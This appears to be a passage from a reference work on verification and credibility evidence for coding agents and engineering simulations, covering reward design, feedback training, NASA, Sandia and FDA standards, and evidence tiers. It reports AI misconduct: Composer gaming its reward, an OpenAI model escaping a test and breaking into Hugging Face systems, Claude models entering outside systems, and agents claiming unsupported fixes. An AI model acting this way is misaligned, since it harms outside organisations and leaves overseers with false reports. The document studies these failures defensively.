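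*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing recovery this way, partly because recovery attempts have caused severe failures in cloud systems. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) contains 65 cases in which researchers inserted performance faults into services. Three experts tried to identify each fault from the running system's behaviour and checked for obvious signs that it was artificial. The researchers don't claim the faults are equivalent to natural ones.

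### A reward weighted by consequences

Suppose an agent writes patches for a program that records customers' orders. A patch that fails the ordinary tests gets no reward. The developers run each patch that passes under three conditions, and weight each condition by how often it occurs and how much harm a failure would do. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Frequency | Consequence of failure | Frequency × consequence |
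|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Retry after a time-out | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Crash during writing | 0.1 | 50 | 5.0 |

The reward is

reward = G × Σ(f × c × s) / Σ(f × c)

where G is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, f is a condition's frequency, c is the consequence of failure, and s is the share of runs in which the patch works under that condition. The weights add up to 7.7, so a patch that handles only normal load scores 0.7/7.7, or 0.09.

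| Conditions the patch handles | Tests alone | Weighted by frequency | Weighted by frequency and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Normal load and retries | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Normal load and crashes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tests alone give all four patches the same reward. Weighting by frequency would rank the patch that handles retries above the one that handles crashes. Also weighting by harm reverses that order, because a crash during writing is half as common as a retry but does five times as much harm.

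The result depends heavily on the weights. If the consequence of a crash were 5 instead of 50, the patch that handles retries would score 0.84 and the one that handles crashes 0.38. Developers can estimate the frequencies from logs, so an error in the frequencies is part of the model gap. The consequences depend on what the people responsible for the program care about, so an error in those values is part of the requirement gap.

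Injecting failures makes this kind of reward practical. A real crash might occur once in a million writes, but developers can cause a thousand in an afternoon and weight the results to reflect how rare real crashes are. A weighted average can still hide a serious fault, because a patch that always loses data in a crash could score 0.35. If such data loss is never acceptable, a patch should have to preserve data in a crash to earn any reward, just as it has to pass the tests.

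### Staged release

Krentsel and colleagues recommend exposing a new program to the real world in steps. Shadow deployment follows replay. In this step, the program receives a copy of live traffic, but users never see its output. The developers then release it to a small "canary" group, and finally to everyone else in stages, with automatic health checks and a tested way to return to the old version.

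In shadow deployment, developers can see crashes and slow responses, but not how people would have reacted to the output. Jha and colleagues add that the results are hard to reproduce, because the model's outputs and the state of its environment vary from run to run. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, so developers can compare how each group responds. These tests take weeks to produce a clear result and can make the product worse for some users in the meantime.

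Small releases can also miss rare faults. If a fault spoils one request in 10,000, a canary group that makes 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of never encountering it. The group would have to make about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and someone would still have to notice the failure.

### What users accept, correct and complain about

The simplest feedback is whether someone accepts a suggestion. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses this to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

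0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they used the editor equally often. The main improvement was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions.

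A user's corrections contain more information than a rejection. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud on the code that programmers eventually left where the model had made a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The paper treats the final code as correct because the programmer is responsible for it. This assumption seems too strong, because the system records the code when the programmer moves on to another part of the work, possibly before anyone has run it.

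The Qwen Team used 125,528 longer sessions between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied people usually just ask for the next thing.

The team compared three ways to train on these conversations. Plain fine-tuning taught the model to imitate all the assistant's work equally. The second gave slightly more weight to work that users liked and slightly less to work they disliked. The third, Span-KTO, made approved stretches of work more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the model.

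On Aone-bench, a private benchmark of software engineering tasks, Span-KTO scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO scored 59.8% and plain fine-tuning 54.2%. Plain fine-tuning ignores the feedback labels, so the improvement reflects how Span-KTO uses them and not just exposure to more conversations.

In a test of the second method, giving the disliked work no weight lowered the average score on three SWE-bench variants from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because even rejected attempts contain a lot of sound code.

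These results show that user feedback can improve benchmark scores, but not that users were happier with the new model, because the team reported no user trial. The largest gain was on a private benchmark, so outsiders can't check it. The team also reported each method's best checkpoint and compared settings for Span-KTO on the SWE-bench variants, so the scores on those benchmarks may be somewhat too high.

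*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on responses from people using it. The company collects the responses, updates the model, runs its usual benchmarks to catch regressions and releases the new version, all in about five hours. In an A/B test, reported without margins of error, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

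Composer also found ways to exploit this reward. Cursor initially discarded any attempt in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done.

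That argument holds only for faults that users notice. Someone who tries a new order form for ten minutes will see whether it looks good and accepts an order, but probably not what happens if the server crashes while saving one. Their approval is therefore closer to the frequency-weighted score, in which a patch that handles only normal load gets 0.7. An agent can win more approval by writing attractive pages and confident summaries without making the code any sounder.

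There is some evidence that pleasing people is different from completing a task. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study, the automatic success score was largely unrelated to how people rated the interaction. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing agents' code. Their approval would be a particularly poor guide to hidden faults. The Qwen Team's judge rated 98.9% of users' evaluations as reasonable, but it relied on the same conversations and, like the users, could have missed faults that appeared later.

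One remedy is to use feedback from users to assess what they can judge, such as whether the agent understood the request, and injected failures to test what they can't see.

### Reverts, incidents and other late outcomes

Some faults show up only after months of use, when a team reverts a change, repairs it or investigates an outage. These outcomes reflect real operating conditions, but they arrive too late for fast training. If Cursor releases a new model every five hours, a fault that appears after 90 days comes 432 releases later. Cursor's method works best with data from the current model, so feedback that old would be hard to use as a direct reward and is more useful for improving tests.

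Late outcomes also have many possible causes. A team may revert sound code because a customer changed their mind, or keep bad code because nobody uses it. Comparisons between agents can also mislead if one gets harder tasks. Suppose teams revert 2% of simple changes and 20% of difficult ones, whichever of two agents wrote them. If one agent gets 90 simple tasks and 10 difficult ones, teams revert 3.8% of its work. If the other gets 50 of each, they revert 11%, almost three times as much, even though the agents are equally good.

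Assigning tasks to agents at random solves this problem. Where that isn't possible, developers can compare changes of similar difficulty, though they may not know everything that made a task difficult. Measuring how long an edit survives, as Cursor does, gives an earlier signal but can't distinguish good code from neglected code.

### Revising requirements and tests after release

Late evidence can also improve the material an agent works from. Krentsel and colleagues propose an "assurance-revision loop" around the agent's usual cycle of writing and testing. When evidence weakens confidence in a program, before or after release, the people responsible for it:

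1. save what they need to reproduce the behaviour;
2. work out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the environment model, the evaluator or a safeguard;
3. revise whatever was at fault;
4. have the agent write and test the program again;
5. release it gradually, with limits on who is exposed and a tested way to recover.

Suppose a customer's order goes through twice after a time-out. If the requirements already ruled this out and the environment model included time-outs, the tests were too weak, so the team adds a test for this case and fixes the program. If the requirements never mentioned duplicate orders, someone with authority has to decide what should happen and write it down. If the team had assumed that time-outs never occur, it has to correct the environment model. It would also update the frequency of retries in the weighted reward.

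Patching only the program would fix this fault but leave the next agent to work from the same incomplete requirements and tests. Training on user feedback could make the fault less likely, but it changes a model's internal parameters, which people can't easily inspect. A colleague can read and dispute a revised requirement or test.

Krentsel and colleagues also recommend programs that check whether the environment model's assumptions hold in live use. Such a program could warn the team that time-outs have become more common before any customer gets a duplicate order. Teams also need to review their repairs. For example, a team that doubles a time limit to cope with a slow service should undo the change once the service is fast again.

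Most parts of this loop are established engineering practice, but combining them is a proposal whose benefit for coding agents has not been measured. Krentsel and colleagues call for benchmarks with changing conditions and hidden omissions in the requirements, to test whether a team of people and agents can find them. The loop also depends on human attention, which Krentsel and colleagues expect to become the scarcest resource as agents write more code.

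### Privacy and harm to outsiders

Records of real work can contain confidential code, customers' data and passwords. Removing names doesn't make a company's source code anonymous, and OpenAI's finding that models could reproduce public bug fixes from memory suggests that they might also reproduce private code. Companies can ask for consent, remove secrets and let only the customer whose work trained a model use it. But keeping data private makes results harder to check. Harvest contains Meta's own code, so Meta can't publish it and has released only the method.

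Live tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Krentsel and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and looked for the test's answers by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a configuration error and entered other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

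Three runs in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but training can involve far more attempts than that, and rewarding success makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever worked. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend blocking network access by default, giving agents as few permissions as possible and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. These precautions make the test less realistic, but this is usually worth accepting for injected failures and untested agents, because developers can add real conditions later, once they have evidence that the program is safe enough.

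### Conditions kept out of the reward

Once developers reward an agent for its behaviour under a condition, that condition counts as calibration and can no longer be used to validate the agent. If an agent has trained on normal load, retries and crashes during writes, a perfect score on those three shows that it learned to handle them, but is only weak evidence that it can handle a full disk or two customers ordering the last item at the same moment. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of failure out of training and use them only in the final evaluation.

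Traffic from a later month or from another organisation makes a stricter test than a random tenth held back from the same records. The random tenth isn't enough, because it shares users, machines and habits with the rest. Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that had learned from Tencent Cloud's own developers, and found that the improvement carried over to outside users.

The measure of success should also differ from the reward. If Cursor rewards Composer for avoiding dissatisfied replies from users, a fall in those replies mainly shows that the training worked as intended. A fall in outages would be better evidence that the code had improved, provided outages were not part of the reward.

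Developers need new held-back conditions once they have used the old ones to choose between versions. One way to get them is to replace tasks continually, as Meta does. Real use also reveals new conditions when agents fail unexpectedly. Developers can first use each of these conditions to test agents that never trained on it. They can then add it to the reward, but will need another condition for validation.

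## How credibility standards grade the evidence for a simulation

A manager who has to approve a rocket launch or a heart pump can't repeat all the simulations behind it. Engineers have developed ways to grade the evidence for a simulation, so managers can see which checks the modellers made and which they skipped. NASA and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, rate the evidence on numbered levels. Under ASME's standard for medical devices, engineers start from the decision and work out how much evidence it needs.

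### NASA's eight factors

NASA began writing its standard for simulations after the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, and issued the permanent version, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008. Babula, Bertch and colleagues explain the standard's credibility scale in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. Engineers who present a simulation result must also report its uncertainty, any caveats and its rating on the scale, and the decision maker then judges whether to believe the result. The scale rates the results, and the rigour of the work behind them, against factors that affect credibility, but it "does not purport to measure credibility".

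Each of the eight factors gets a level from 0 to 4, where 0 means insufficient evidence. The verification levels run from checking the mathematical model, through testing the code's key features, to estimates showing that numerical errors are small for every important feature. For validation, the simulation's results must agree with textbook cases at level 1, with experiments on simple problems or with a more detailed simulation at level 2, with experiments on something close to the real system and its environment at level 3, and with measurements of the real system in real use at level 4.

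Five of the factors also take technical review into account:

factor score = (1 − w) × evidence + w × review

The weight w can't exceed 0.3, so a factor with no evidence can't score above 1.2, even with the best possible review. The overall score is the lowest of the eight factor scores. Early drafts used a weighted average, but a board of senior NASA engineers replaced it because "a chain is only as strong as its weakest link".

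In 2008, long before the James Webb Space Telescope launched, Babula and colleagues tried the scale on a model of vibrations that could blur the telescope's images. They projected the scores the model would have just before launch if all the planned tests and reviews went well.

| Factor | Question | Projected score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did the programmers implement the model correctly, and how large is the numerical error? | 1.3 | The team had no record of the software vendor's tests of key features |
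| Validation | How well do the results match measurements? | 3.0 | Engineers would test the main parts on the ground |
| Input pedigree | How trustworthy is the input data? | 3.0 | Ground tests would cover all significant inputs |
| Results uncertainty | How uncertain are the results? | 2.3 | The model was too large for random sampling |
| Results robustness | Which inputs change the results most? | 2.3 | Analysts would check only a few inputs |
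| Use history | Has the model worked before? | 4.0 | The software had a long record in spaceflight |
| Management | How well did the team manage the work? | 3.0 | A NASA team regularly reproduced the contractor's results |
| People qualifications | How qualified were the modellers? | 4.0 | They had at least ten years' experience |

With w = 0.3, the verification score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, which is also the overall score because it is the lowest of the eight factor scores. Their average is 2.9, which would have hidden the gap in verification, but using the minimum made a well-supported model look weak. Verification scored low because documents were missing, not because of a known bug, and the same commercial software got the top mark for use history. Babula and colleagues call this a "catch 22" that later versions of the standard should fix.

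The other scores also required judgement. The telescope was too big to test whole. Its optics and instruments operate in extreme cold, but engineers would test them at room temperature. The team planned to correct for this by testing the materials and one small structure at low temperature. Babula and colleagues considered level 3 for validation "certainly arguable", and another assessor might reasonably have chosen level 2.

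### What NASA changed

NASA has revised the standard twice, and neither revision has an overall score.

| Version | Factors | How NASA combines them |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Eight | Weighted average of evidence and review within five factors, then the lowest factor as the overall score |
| 2016 | Eight, with the pedigree of the data used to build the model added and people's qualifications removed | No weights and no overall score |
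| 2024 | Five for the model's capability and six for a particular set of results, with technical review as a separate factor in each group | No weights and no overall score |

In the 2016 revision, NASA explained that the levels are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. Level 4 is better than level 2 but not twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Averaging the levels treats these steps as equal. Even taking the minimum assumes that level 2 for verification is comparable with level 2 for validation, and NASA now advises against such comparisons.

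NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) separates the two groups of factors because a model's builders are often not its users. The builders rate the model's capability by the time they release it. Each user then rates the results of a particular application, including how well the proposed use matches the uses the builders allowed.

Suppose a team releases the drag-free program from the earlier sections for steel balls rolling off tables, with thorough tests and measurements. Its capability ratings could be high. But if someone uses it for a parcel falling 100 metres, the rating for that use is 0, because even level 1 requires the model's assumptions to be acceptable for the proposed use. The 2008 version required users to document this comparison but had no factor for it. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies the standard.

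### Sandia's maturity model

Oberkampf and Trucano, together with their colleague Martin Pilch, developed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) at Sandia in 2007. It rates six elements from 0 to 3:

- how faithfully the model represents the system's shape and parts
- how well it represents the physics and materials
- code verification
- solution verification
- validation
- analysis of uncertainty and of sensitivity to the inputs

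The criteria for code verification and validation show what separates the levels.

| Level | Code verification | Validation | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no formal testing | Few or no comparisons with measurements | Not required |
| 1 | Regular tests of the code and a few comparisons with known solutions | Comparisons of limited relevance, or with largely unknown experimental uncertainty | Not required |
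| 2 | Observed order of accuracy for some algorithms | Comparisons for some key quantities, with well-understood uncertainty in most of the simpler experiments | Some, which can be internal or informal |
| 3 | Observed order of accuracy for all important algorithms | Comparisons for all important quantities under relevant conditions, many of them blind | Independent |

A team can reach level 2 with an informal review by its own colleagues, but level 3 requires independent reviewers, such as the customer or people from another organisation. Solution verification at level 3 also requires independent analysts to repeat the important simulations. These analysts use the same software, so they may catch a wrong input but will probably reproduce any bug in the code.

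The PCMM also limits how highly a team can rate validation if it has neglected verification:

highest validation level = min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

The same limit applies to the analysis of uncertainty. If either kind of verification is at level 0, validation can't go above level 2. This limit is only a mild guard against errors that cancel. The programmer in the earlier example who left out a factor of 2 could still reach level 2 by carefully comparing the program with real falls.

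A high validation level in the PCMM means that the team measured the model's accuracy carefully, whether or not the model is accurate. Even the drag-free program could get level 3 for validation if independent reviewers approved a thorough set of experiments on falling parcels. NASA's scale is stricter here because, from level 2 upwards, the results must also agree with the measurements by a criterion that the project sets in advance.

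The PCMM's developers kept accuracy requirements out of the ratings. They wanted assessors to record what a team had done before anyone asked whether it was enough, since an assessor who knows that a project needs level 2 may be tempted to award it. The project then compares the ratings with its requirements. In the developers' example, a model's six ratings, in the order listed above, are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, while the project needs 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Only the ratings for physics and code verification meet the requirements, and the largest shortfall is in uncertainty analysis.

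The ratings are meant to start a discussion of the supporting evidence, and Swiler and Knupp insist in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* that this discussion accompany them. *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues) describes a later version as a tool for drawing out experts' judgements and communicating how complete the work is. Sandia still uses the approach, and *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) adapts it to machine-learning models, which don't start from equations that anyone could verify.

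### Matching the evidence to the decision

Rigorous checks take time and money, and not every simulation needs them. NASA decides how strictly to apply its standard by considering how much a simulation influences a decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. It rates each factor on a five-level scale.

When a simulation is the only evidence for a decision that could kill someone, NASA sees a clear case for following the whole standard. If engineers have ample flight data for such a decision and the simulation hardly affects it, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority can choose how much of the standard to follow. If a wrong decision would have negligible consequences, there is no pressing reason to apply the standard, even when the simulation is the only evidence.

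ASME's V&V 40 (2018), the standard for medical devices, makes these two considerations the basis of the whole procedure. It calls their combination model risk. CompBioMed, a European project on computational medicine, sets out the steps:

1. State the question of interest, which is the problem to solve whether or not anyone uses a model.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer.
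3. Assess the model risk.
4. Set goals for the evidence, with stricter goals for a higher risk.
5. Plan the verification and validation work and carry it out.
6. Decide whether the model is credible enough for that context of use.

If the team can't meet the goals, it can change the context of use. For example, it might add laboratory tests so that the decision depends less on the model. An error in the model would then be less likely to cause a wrong decision, although the model would be no better.

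### One blood pump, two uses

V&V 40's developers illustrate the standard with a generic centrifugal blood pump. The spinning rotor that moves the blood can also tear red blood cells (haemolysis), and a fluid dynamics model predicts how much damage it does. The question of interest is whether that damage is acceptable.

The example considers the same model for a pump that keeps blood circulating for a few hours during heart surgery and for a ventricular assist device, which helps a failing heart to pump. Patients depend on assist devices for longer, and *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) classes them as higher-risk devices. Underestimating the damage is therefore likely to have worse consequences for a patient with an assist device. If the model influences both decisions equally, its use for the assist device has the higher model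 risk and needs stronger evidence.

V&V 40 divides the evidence into credibility factors, such as numerical error and the choice of test conditions, and the team sets a goal for each. The goals below are illustrative and don't come from the published example.

| Evidence | Pump for surgery | Assist device |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | Show that the result settles as the grid gets finer | Also estimate the remaining error |
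| Test conditions | Typical speed and flow | The full range of speeds and flows |
| Test samples | One pump | Several pumps, to include differences in manufacture |
| Comparison with measurements | Difference between predicted and measured damage | Also the uncertainty in both values |

A model that meets the goals in the middle column is good enough for surgery but not yet for the assist device. The team can build on the earlier evidence.

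If the maker of the assist device instead measured blood damage in the laboratory under every important condition, and used the model only to choose which conditions to test first, the evidence for the model could be weaker than if the model replaced those tests. A wrong decision would still have serious consequences, but the model would have much less influence on the decision.

The evidence a model needs also depends on the setting, even when the device is the same. Goodin and Taskin review two case studies that apply V&V 40 to models of assist devices on the test bench and in patients. A model that matches bench measurements needs further evidence before anyone relies on it for patients, because a bench reproduces only some of the conditions in a living body.

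Modellers can use some validation data collected by others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, provides measurements of blood damage from several laboratories for a simple nozzle and a generic pump. FDA's *Hemolysis Dataset for Validating Computational Fluid Dynamic (CFD) Simulation* (2026) recommends using these for early validation, before modellers assess a model of their own device. In an FDA study, scientists ran the generic pump under six operating conditions and compared the measurements with predictions from modellers who hadn't seen them. Good agreement is evidence that a modelling method works on pumps of this kind, but that evidence may not apply to a manufacturer's pump with narrower gaps or a faster rotor.

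V&V 40 doesn't specify how much evidence a given risk requires, and the company that builds a model usually proposes the ratings for influence and consequence. A company that wants to save money has a reason to rate both too low, so the procedure works best when a regulator or another independent reviewer can challenge those ratings.

### The FDA's guidance

The FDA adopted this risk-based approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, its final guidance of November 2023. The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, not stand-alone machine-learning models. It sorts evidence into eight categories, including code verification and comparisons with bench tests and with measurements in living subjects. A model's fit to its calibration data has a separate category, so a company can't present that fit as validation.

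In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that help establish whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. Its seven steps closely follow V&V 40, starting with defining the question of interest and ending with deciding whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

One example in the FDA guidance concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model predicts which patients are at low risk of the reaction, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. If the decision is based on the model alone, the model's influence is high and a mistake could be fatal, so the model risk is high. If doctors also had good evidence about each patient's risk from other sources, the model's influence would be lower. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies can propose another approach.

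### What a rating can hide

A single number can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model has level 0 for code verification, level 3 for solution verification and the highest levels the PCMM then allows for the other four elements. Its ratings are 3, 3, 0, 3, 2 and 2, which average 2.2 out of 3 even though nobody has properly tested the code. The minimum rating shows the problem but leaves out how the model rates on the other elements, so a model with 0 for all six would get the same score.

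The PCMM's developers advise against combining the ratings. But they found that managers often insist on a summary, so they recommend always giving the minimum, average and maximum together. In their example of four subsystems with six ratings each, these are 0, 1.1 and 2.0. SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, also proposes a summary, a qualitative "credibility level" to help engineers and managers communicate.

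Rating models separately also doesn't show how credible they are when combined, because two well-tested models can still exchange data in the wrong units or at the wrong time. Babula and colleagues tried to rate two larger simulations that used the Webb telescope's vibration model, but found this so difficult that they rated only the vibration model.

Standards can also encourage people to complete forms instead of doing the work. NASA's software handbook points out that the 2008 standard's main requirements for verification and validation cover only documentation. According to NASA, a team that did neither could meet them with "a clear statement to that effect".

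This rule makes sense because a manager who reads that a model rates 0 for validation, meaning nobody validated it, is better informed than one who reads nothing. But the rule works only if the manager reads the ratings and is willing to reject the result. A report that says "compliant with NASA-STD-7009" but leaves out the ratings would be misleading.

### Whether grading improves decisions

Zang, Barth and colleagues, in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, describe NASA's early experience with the 2008 standard. For the Ares I-X test rocket, reading the standard, making the assessment and preparing a briefing took about a day. Lockheed Martin estimated that following the standard on the Orion spacecraft would add a few per cent to its modelling costs. Lockheed Martin already had mature software processes, so a company without such processes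 would probably spend more.

Many people at NASA resisted the standard even though senior management supported it. Some engineers saw the scale as a challenge to their competence, and modellers objected most to the rating of people's qualifications, which strongly influenced decision makers. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's robotic missions, accepted the requirements but opposed the scale. Its project managers wanted to see the underlying data, and the laboratory preferred an optional checklist that each project could adapt.

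The lead systems engineer on Ares I-X found the documentation requirements useful when preparing the final records. The PCMM's developers report that assessments led to conversations between modellers and their customers that would not otherwise have happened. These reports make it plausible that grading helps people notice missing evidence, but they come largely from people who developed or promoted the schemes, and they don't compare decisions made with and without ratings.

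Ratings can also mislead. The PCMM's developers found that users commonly took a higher rating to mean that a model's predictions had become more accurate. Suppose a team starts to model variations in the strength of welded joints and finds that they have a large effect. Its rating for uncertainty rises from 0 to 1 because it has learned how uncertain its predictions are, but the predictions are no more accurate than before.

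To test directly whether grading works, researchers could use simulations whose accuracy they already know. They could give two groups of managers the same reports, show the ratings to only one group, and compare how often each group relied on an inaccurate simulation or rejected an accurate one. They would also need several assessors to rate each simulation independently, because ratings that depend mainly on the assessor can't be a reliable guide.

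## Evidence tiers for claims by and about coding agents

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually reports something like "the bug is fixed", which a reviewer can check by testing the code. The agent's developer might advertise that it "resolves 80% of issues", but that rate depends on which tasks the developer chose, how many attempts the agent had at each one and how the developer scored them.

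Neither a coding agent's success rate nor the correctness of a single patch is good evidence for the other. A patch from an agent with an 80% success rate may be one of the 20% that fail, and one working patch reveals little about the rate. Engineers who grade the evidence for simulations first ask exactly what a result supports, and the same question applies to claims about a success rate or a patch.

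### What a passing check shows

An agent can pass the right test and still be wrong about what it has fixed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in Django, a Python web framework. Django's command-line tools write through an object whose flush method had no effect, although flushing is supposed to immediately send on any output held in memory.

An agent using a small Qwen model changed the write method so that every write also caused a flush, but left the flush method broken. The official test writes "Working...", calls flush, writes "OK" and then checks whether any flush reached the underlying output, so the flushes caused by the writes were enough to pass it. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called flush, nothing happened. The patch also crashed on outputs that can write but not flush, which had worked before.

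An agent using another small model, Devstral, repaired the flush method properly. The official test failed before this repair and passed afterwards, as it did with the bad patch, so its results can't be used to tell the two patches apart.

Gao describes a piece of evidence by five items, which show where the agent's claim went wrong.

| Item | Meaning | The Qwen patch |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | A digest, or short fingerprint, of the exact source code | The patched Django code |
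| Check | The test that ran | The official flush test |
| Phase | When the event happened, such as during startup, the test itself or cleanup | During the test itself |
| Operation | The action that the claim is about | An explicit call to flush |
| Witness | The recorded event that made the check pass | Two flushes, both caused by writes |

The witness came from a different operation, so it doesn't support the claim that explicit flushing works. Even the official repair passed when Gao removed the flush call from the test, apparently because Python flushes an output object when discarding it.

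In another Django task, an agent's edit used a name without importing it, in a function that the test program needed at startup. The program crashed before running either of the two requested test suites, but the agent reported that it had fixed the bug. Gao records such a result as "unknown" because the tests neither passed nor failed. When Gao restored the original function during startup only, the tests ran and failed.

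Agents can also reach the right verdict but describe the evidence wrongly. Gao gave two language models the records of 16 checks, sometimes with information missing, and collected 128 responses. The models delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but only 95 of those responses also got the facts right and claimed no more than the evidence supported. Of the rest, 16 misreported a fact and 11 got the facts right but claimed too much. In a different experiment, one model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32, because it sometimes declined to draw a conclusion that the facts supported.

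These experiments used few tasks and don't show how often such errors occur. Tracing every event isn't always necessary. In two of Gao's other cases, running more of the project's existing tests caught a bad repair.

### Deciding in advance what to demonstrate

For each requirement, Sion and April's Verification Contract lists guarantees that a test could disprove and the evidence each one needs. A person approves the contract before the agent writes any code, so the agent can't adjust the claims to fit its program.

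One requirement in their example is that users can read only the documents they own. One guarantee is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. The evidence includes random sequences of requests, and tests that detect every fault deliberately introduced into the access checks. The contract lists administrators' access as an open question.

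After testing, an assurance report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. In the example, the document rule is verified, but the rule that a retried payment must not create a second transaction is violated. The report includes the sequence that broke the second rule: a payment request, a time-out, a retry and two saved transactions. It also lists simultaneous retries on several copies of the service as not verified, since the test environment didn't include them.

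The report recommends blocking the release, but a person decides whether to block it. The report gives no overall trust score because, according to Sion and April, there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. NASA dropped the overall score from its simulation standard for a similar reason.

A list of results is also more useful than a "block" verdict alone when the tests are wrong. If the report shows which tests the builder disputes and why, a reviewer can settle the dispute quickly. The builder gets the inputs that broke its program but not the test code, which makes it harder to write code that merely passes the tests.

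In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) record whether the evidence is complete separately from whether it is favourable. Such a report needs this distinction because a label such as "fully tested" can hide a failure. In one of their tests, a fluid-flow simulation supplied all the required evidence, and that evidence led to a verdict of "fail".

Sion and April's contract and report are illustrations. In their experiment, the testers worked directly from the specification and produced neither document.

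### Five tiers for a payment claim

The scale below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. It grades the evidence for one claim, that retrying a payment never charges a customer twice.

| Tier | Example of evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Bare assertion | The agent writes that retries are safe | Nothing a reviewer can check | Everything |
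| 1. The agent's recorded checks | A log shows that the agent sent a payment twice and found one charge | This version of the code handled that retry | Retries the agent didn't think of, and any misreading of the specification |
| 2. Independent hidden checks | A separate tester retries after a time-out and from a new login session | The code follows the written rule in these tests | Crashes, heavy load and several servers |
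| 3. Representative operating conditions | A copy of the live system handles recorded traffic, simultaneous retries and deliberate crashes | The rule held under the conditions that engineers reproduced | Conditions they didn't reproduce |
| 4. Observed results in use | Three months of bank records match customers' orders | Double charges were absent or rare in that period | Rarer events and later changes |

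The agent's log is stronger evidence if it includes Gao's five items. Suppose the second request failed because the login had expired. The customer would still be charged only once, but the log would contain no evidence that the payment code detects a retry. A reviewer can rule out this failure only if the log shows that the second request reached the payment code.

The independent tester may still share the agent's assumptions about the environment. If both assume a single server, neither will test what happens when two servers receive the same retry at the same moment. Each server might find no earlier charge and charge the customer. Engineers can expose this fault by sending simultaneous retries to different servers in a copy of the live system.

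Live results can also reveal a gap in the requirements. Suppose the app attaches a code, called a key, to each payment, and the rule allows one charge per key. A customer who presses "pay" in two browser tabs may create two keys and be charged twice for one purchase, even though the program followed the rule.

Testing and live use cannot establish that a failure will never happen. If a service handles 100,000 retries without a double charge, the true rate is probably below about 3 in 100,000 (the 95% upper limit, assuming the retries are independent and typical of later ones). At that rate, a company with a million retries a year could still charge about 30 customers twice. A proof could establish that the code never charges twice, but only under its assumptions about the database and the bank.

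### Why a profile works better than a ladder

A higher tier doesn't always mean better evidence. Suppose a small trial with real customers includes 40 retries and no double charges. This result is in the top tier because it was observed in real use, but it is compatible with a double-charge rate of up to about 7%. A test with 100,000 simulated retries and deliberate crashes would be one tier lower but much more informative about most faults. Some good evidence, such as a formal proof or the power balance that exposed the energy-creating motor, doesn't fit into any tier.

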